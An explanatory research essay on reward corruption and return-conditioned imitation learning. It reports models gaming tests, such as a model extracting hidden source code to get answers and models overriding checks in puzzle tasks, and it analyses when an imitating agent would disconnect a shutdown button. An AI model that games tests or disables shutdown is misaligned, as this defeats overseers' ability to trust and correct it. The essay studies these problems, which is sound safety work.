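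A different test starts from the proportion of situations in which the reward is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward of each state from the reward the agent observes. The paper first shows that without any assumption about the errors, no agent can do well in every case, because each world has a counterpart with the same observed rewards and the opposite true rewards, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which one it is in.

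They then assume that at most $b$ of the $N$ states have a wrong reward. Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and high rewards are common enough that at least $(1-\delta)N$ states qualify. In the worst case, all $b$ wrong states are among them and have a true reward of 0. The average true reward is then still at least

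$$\delta\left(1-\frac{b}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

This is largest when $\delta=1-\sqrt{b/N}$. Regret is the amount of true reward per step that an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, so with this threshold

$$\text{regret}\le 1-\left(1-\sqrt{b/N}\right)^2$$

The regret is at most about 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of states have a wrong reward, and at most 0.19 if 1 per cent do. Under the same assumptions, a maximiser can have a regret close to 1, because it seeks the state with the highest observed reward, even if that is the only state whose reward is wrong.

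The agent must be able to reach every state and stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues say this condition typically fails in practice. Their version for more general environments can have a much weaker guarantee, and they describe the algorithm as unsuitable for practical use.

Their experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, with Q-learning as the maximiser.

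| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles and one bad one, a random choice lands on a goal tile four times in five, which would give an average of 0.72. The results are close to that. With one goal tile the choice should be even, but the agent did worse, especially at the highest threshold. The regret bound doesn't cover this grid, where most tiles have a low reward. Results also vary widely between runs, since an agent that picks one tile and stays there either does well or gets almost nothing.

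Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to a boat-racing game in which a reinforcement learner drove in circles to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so an agent that accepts a score 20 per cent below the maximum could choose among many ways of winning. The score an operator has to give up to make exploits rare depends on how far exploits outscore intended behaviour, and on how much intended behaviour scores nearly as well.

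### Are today's recordings free of exploits?

The strongest protection in the scoring-bug example came from data without any exploits. Recordings of human drivers or chess players may have none, but developers increasingly train language models on text and code that other models wrote, and those models sometimes cheat.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

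| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95 per cent interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| By leaving the attempt out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its standard rule counts cheating as failure, so labels made by that rule would steer a policy away from the cheating METR detected. But a scorer that only checked whether the tests passed would label the cheating a success, and a policy trained on those labels would cheat more often when asked to succeed.

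The problem is worst on hard tasks. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 1 per cent of its attempts at any task. If it also solves the task honestly in half of its attempts, about 2 per cent of its successes are cheats. If it solves the task honestly in only one attempt in 1,000, the share is 91 per cent. A developer who keeps only successful attempts may therefore get nearly clean data for easy tasks but mostly exploits for hard ones, where improvement matters most.

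In the second part of the arithmetic-puzzle study, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which rarely cheated. They kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way of preparing training data. About 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. They used the data to fine-tune models that hadn't learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After this imitation stage, the models still almost never cheated. But when reinforcement learning followed, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and the rate in the final evaluation went as high as 96 per cent. One model of similar size, Llama3.1-8B, hardly cheated.

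Imitation had kept the exploit rare, as expected from the scoring-bug example, and reward maximisation then made it common. In another test, with 2,000 training examples, models started cheating sooner when cheating made up a larger share of the data. The data also seem to have influenced how they cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from o4-mini's solutions, overrode the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had no such examples, had changed the puzzle.

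Cheating can also be more common in a clone's answers than in its training data. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the imitation stage with Qwen3-8B and found cheating in 4.7 per cent of its answers, about four times the share in the training data. One possible reason is that o4-mini tended to cheat in the recordings when it couldn't find a solution, and a weaker model imitating it would get stuck more often.

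One repair is to detect the exploits and lower their labels. Ward and colleagues tried the equivalent in reinforcement learning, penalising the model whenever a monitor detected cheating, but the monitor recognised only one kind. That kind disappeared, while another, removing the check that each number is used only once, rose from 1.6 per cent of answers to about 26 per cent. An ideal return-conditioned policy would be less sensitive to the missed exploits. If half of the recorded answers still passed after the relabelling, conditioning on a pass could at most double the missed exploits' share, from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. Repeatedly training the policy on its own passing answers would remove that limit.

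Imitating data with many exploits can also make a model worse at the true task. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), researchers took attempts from a model that was partway through learning to cheat and fine-tuned on some of them. Fine-tuning lowered the score on the true task from 19.6 per cent to 15.9 per cent with attempts chosen at random, and to 15.4 per cent with attempts selected by an existing detector of cheating.

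Removing every exploit from the recordings doesn't guarantee a policy without them, because the model might have learned how to cheat in earlier training. As an alternative to filtering, Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and fine-tuned it on recordings of other language models' programming work, which included some cheating. The recordings marked as cheating changed only one set, which the researchers removed after training. When a prompt encouraged cheating, the resulting model never cheated, and it solved about as many tasks as a model fine-tuned on perfectly filtered data.

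## Do the demonstrations supply values that the labels leave out?

Recordings can contain unlabelled good habits as well as unlabelled exploits. People doing a task avoid damage that nobody thought to mention, and a policy that copies them may avoid it too. This is the best argument for seeing return-conditioned imitation as a way to learn values, since the labels would need to cover only part of what matters and the demonstrators' habits would supply the rest.

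### The vase that nobody broke

Sam Marks argues in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that demonstrations can supply values the labels leave out. Suppose the people in the recordings never knocked over a vase, because they know people don't like broken vases. Knocking one over would then be unlike anything in the data, so a policy that imitates the data is unlikely to do it, whatever the labels measure. Marks expects the same for other bad behaviour that would earn a high score, including reward hacking.

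The post makes an analogy to pictures of cats. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A model that has learned to imitate captioned pictures draws a normal cat when the caption is "cat", because it has learned from the pictures what the caption leaves out, such as how many heads a cat has.

Marks describes the case as somewhere between "suggestive argument sketches" and an attempt to justify an intuition. The argument also requires people who can demonstrate a safe way to do the task, even if they do it badly. Marks thinks this is plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company, but less so for managing a power grid. Training on human ratings only requires people who can judge the results.

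### What successful players usually do

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024) applies similar reasoning to shutdown. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. In the post's example, Player 1 plays a game for points, and Player 2 has a button that shuts Player 1 down. Player 1 can disconnect the button, and a reward maximiser would do so as soon as possible. A decision transformer instead predicts what a player with a given score would do, so it should rarely disconnect the button if even very successful players rarely did.

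Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 1 per cent of recorded players disconnect the button, and Player 2 shuts down 5 per cent of the others. Any player who isn't shut down has a 20 per cent chance of a high score. Disconnecting therefore raises the chance of a high score from 19 to 20 per cent, which is enough for a maximiser to do it every time. For an ideal policy that has to match a high score, the probability is

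$$\frac{0.01\times0.20}{0.01\times0.20+0.99\times0.19}\approx0.0105$$

so it disconnects the button in about 1.05 per cent of games, almost the same rate as the demonstrators.

A commenter on *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* argues that this could change if Player 2 might press the button at any step and the operator asked for a far higher score. Suppose reaching that score takes 100 steps, with a 5 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. A player who leaves the button connected has a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting that long. If a player who disconnects it at the start always reaches the score, the same calculation gives a 63 per cent chance that the policy disconnects it. The demonstrators' restraint therefore protects the button only if players often reach the requested score without disconnecting it.

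Raymond D accepts that the result depends entirely on the training data, and expects it to fail if Player 2 needs two successive actions to shut Player 1 down. This is presumably because the first action serves as a warning, after which most players who still reach a high score may be those who disconnected the button.

The argument also applies to constraints that a language model learned in pretraining. A response that was very unlikely stays unlikely when the operator asks for a good outcome, unless other responses rarely produce that outcome. Asking for a very rare success can therefore override constraints that would mostly survive a request for an ordinary one.

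### Twenty broken vases in a thousand

Demonstrators sometimes have accidents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 demonstrators break a vase, the label measures only speed, and the operator asks for the top 100 recordings. The share of those 100 recordings that show a broken vase depends on how many of the 20 demonstrators were fast enough to be included.

| Relation between breaking a vase and speed | Vase-breakers in the top 100 | Rate of breakage (per cent) |
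|---|---|---|
| Careful people are also faster | 0 | 0 |
| Vase-breakers are half as likely as average to be in the top 100 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Running through the vase saves a lot of time | 20 | 20 |

The covariance identity for the gain from labels also holds when breaking a vase replaces true value. An ideal policy therefore preserves an unlabelled value only to the extent that the value correlates with the label. The 20 per cent in the last row is also the maximum under the $1/q$ bound.

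The correlation matters more as the operator asks for better results. Suppose speed scores follow a normal distribution, and breaking a vase raises the average score by one standard deviation. Vases then break in 3.3 per cent of the top half of the recordings, 7.5 per cent of the top tenth and 17 per cent of the top hundredth. Many unstated values probably correlate with the label in this way, because care takes time and effort, and labels often reward saving both.

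If none of the 1,000 demonstrators breaks a vase, an ideal policy that only reweights the recordings never breaks one, however fast it has to be. Marks describes this case. But the clean record only makes a breakage rate above 0.3 per cent unlikely, so a rare shortcut that breaks a vase might still appear once somebody collects more data.

Offline reward maximisers can also benefit from recordings of careful behaviour. Li and colleagues prove that if the data contain only safe states, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will probably stay within them, regardless of the labels. But if the data include 20 broken vases, they cover breaking a vase, so a pessimistic maximiser could break one every time to save one second without violating the guarantee. An imitator does better here because it also takes account of how rarely vases were broken.

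### Close to the vase

Demonstrators who keep away from the vase leave no examples of what to do near it, so a policy that accidentally moves too close may behave wildly, as a commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* points out. Marks agrees that unfamiliar inputs are still a problem. Small errors make such situations common in long tasks. If a policy gets into an unrecorded position once in 1,000 steps, it does so at least once in 39 per cent of 500-step episodes.

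Stopping unsafe recordings early can create the same gap. If a supervisor ends a recording just before the demonstrator hits the vase, the data contain the approach but not the crash, and a policy that copies one action at a time may copy the approach. Li and colleagues note that choosing recorded actions without looking ahead can lead a policy to situations outside the data. A pessimistic planner would avoid the approach because it leads somewhere unknown. Recordings of people who come too close and then back away would help the imitator, but careful demonstrators normally avoid coming that close.

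Marks offers weak evidence that unfamiliar inputs may be less dangerous than this suggests. When given gibberish, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced normal-looking pictures, and GPT-3, an early language model, tried to continue nonsense in a normal way. Marks takes this as a sign that a policy might at least behave predictably and safely when it can't behave competently. But unlike a wrong picture, a normal-looking arm movement can do damage, such as hitting a vase that is in an unusual place.

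Behaviour in unfamiliar situations may also depend on chance in training. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, janus cites research suggesting that models trained on the same data may generalise differently depending on their initial weights. janus considered it an open question whether this is true of large language models. If it is, two policies could match the careful recordings equally well and then treat an unfamiliar vase differently.

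Marks also warns that undesirable behaviour may be very close to desirable behaviour. Suppose demonstrators pass 10 centimetres from the vase, and the policy's path differs from theirs by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The policy hits the vase about 2 per cent of the time, though none of the demonstrators did. The training loss penalises an error towards the vase no more than an equal error away from it. Deception could be similar, since a false report that a job is finished may differ from a true report by a single word.

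The third problem begins when the policy trains on its own output. Marks accepts that, given long enough, the policy could come to treat breaking vases as both normal and highly rewarded. Suppose each round imitates the top-scoring tenth of the previous round's episodes, and breaking a vase always raises the score by one standard deviation. The rate of breakage would rise from 2 per cent to 7.5, then 26, then 65. Marks suggests that if the bad behaviour appears slowly and hesitantly, people can give negative feedback on the first attempts, before it becomes typical. That seems workable for vases, because people can easily see them break. But the feedback works by adding the value of intact vases to the labels, so somebody has to notice that the labels left it out.

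### Faults without labels

Imitation preserves bad habits along with good ones. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 demonstrators walk across the carpet in muddy shoes. If someone adds a large penalty for mud to the labels and the operator again asks for the top 100, half of the selected recordings will still show muddy shoes, because only 50 are clean. If all 1,000 demonstrators had muddy shoes, no relabelling could teach even an ideal policy to take them off. The networks that respond only weakly to their labels would change even less.

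Li and colleagues caution that when the bias in a dataset runs against what the user wants, even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They also find that broad data coverage improves the best policy an algorithm can learn from a correct reward, but can make the algorithm more sensitive to an incorrect one. They suggest deliberately collecting biased data, so that an imperfect reward only has to change the system's behaviour slightly.

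An imitator trained only on recordings of careful people protects whatever those people care about, but the labels can then do little to improve its behaviour. Choosing those people is also a value judgement, because somebody has to decide who counts as careful. That person may consider how people treat vases but not look at their shoes.

### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer a reward that would explain the demonstrators' choices. A second algorithm then searches for the policy that maximises this reward. The demonstrations alone don't determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. The designer therefore has to add assumptions about what the reward can depend on and how people make choices.

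A common assumption is that people take a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Suppose a shortcut through the vase saves 5 seconds, and 2 per cent of demonstrators take it. From their other choices, the algorithm has inferred that each second saved is worth 0.2. If $c$ is the penalty for breaking a vase, then

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}=e^{5\times0.2-c},\qquad c=1+\ln 49\approx4.9$$

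The penalty for breaking the vase, as inferred from the demonstrations, is equivalent to about 24 seconds. A maximiser would never take the 5-second shortcut, so it would eliminate the 2 per cent of breakages that an imitator copies. It could also apply the penalty in a house where nobody had recorded demonstrations. But if a shortcut there saved 30 seconds, it would break the vase every time. The inferred penalty is too low if the demonstrators broke the vase by accident rather than by choice.

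This only works if the designer allowed the reward to depend on vases. Suppose the designer included only travel time, and most of the recorded choices involve no vase. The inferred reward then favours shorter routes, so the maximiser takes the shortcut every time. The data reflected the demonstrators' care for vases, but a reward of that form could not represent it. A return-conditioned imitator would still break vases at a rate between 0 and 20 per cent in the top tenth, depending on the correlation.

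Designers can avoid listing features by using a neural network that computes the reward from camera images. The network might learn to penalise broken vases without anyone naming them. But the maximiser would then search for outcomes to which the network assigns too much reward, possibly in situations that the demonstrators never encountered. Like a programmed reward, the inferred reward would have to be correct in those situations too.

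Inverse reinforcement learning can turn a habit that reflects an unnamed value into a general preference and apply it more consistently than the demonstrators did, but it may drop the habit completely if the reward can't express it. Return-conditioned imitation reproduces the habit about as often as similarly successful demonstrators did. It doesn't separate the value from incidental parts of their behavior, so it has no basis for deciding how much delay to accept to protect a vase in a new house.

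### Measuring what the labels ignore

Experiments designed for other purposes give little direct evidence. Carey's pinball task can't show whether good habits survive successful selection, because selecting high-scoring games hardly improved the game score. The hopper that stayed upright with zero labels can't show this either, because constant labels did not favor any other behavior.

Quark made GPT-2 less toxic using labels that ignored fluency. Training only on the least toxic group of texts lowered toxicity further but made the model's text less fluent. However, this version also learned from less varied text, so a correlation between toxicity and fluency may not fully explain the drop in fluency.

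Marks proposes more direct tests in small grid worlds but reports no results. In one, the human demonstrators avoid pushing a box into a corner, where it would get stuck. In another, they water tomatoes and don't put a bucket over their heads, which would hack the reward. Researchers would first check that the policy behaves well after imitating the demonstrations. They would then let it train on its own episodes and record which bad behaviours appear, how soon, and whether they appear suddenly or hesitantly. A commenter suggests adding artificial exploits to the game NetHack to see whether a model that starts from human games finds them.

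These tests could also vary how many demonstrators push the box and how high a return the operator requests. If no demonstrator pushes it, any push by the policy must come from how the network generalises or from its own later experience. If 2 per cent do, the tests could compare a policy trained only on the recordings with a clone trained on the same recordings without return labels. The difference in how often the two push the box would measure how much of the demonstrators' restraint was lost by using the labels.
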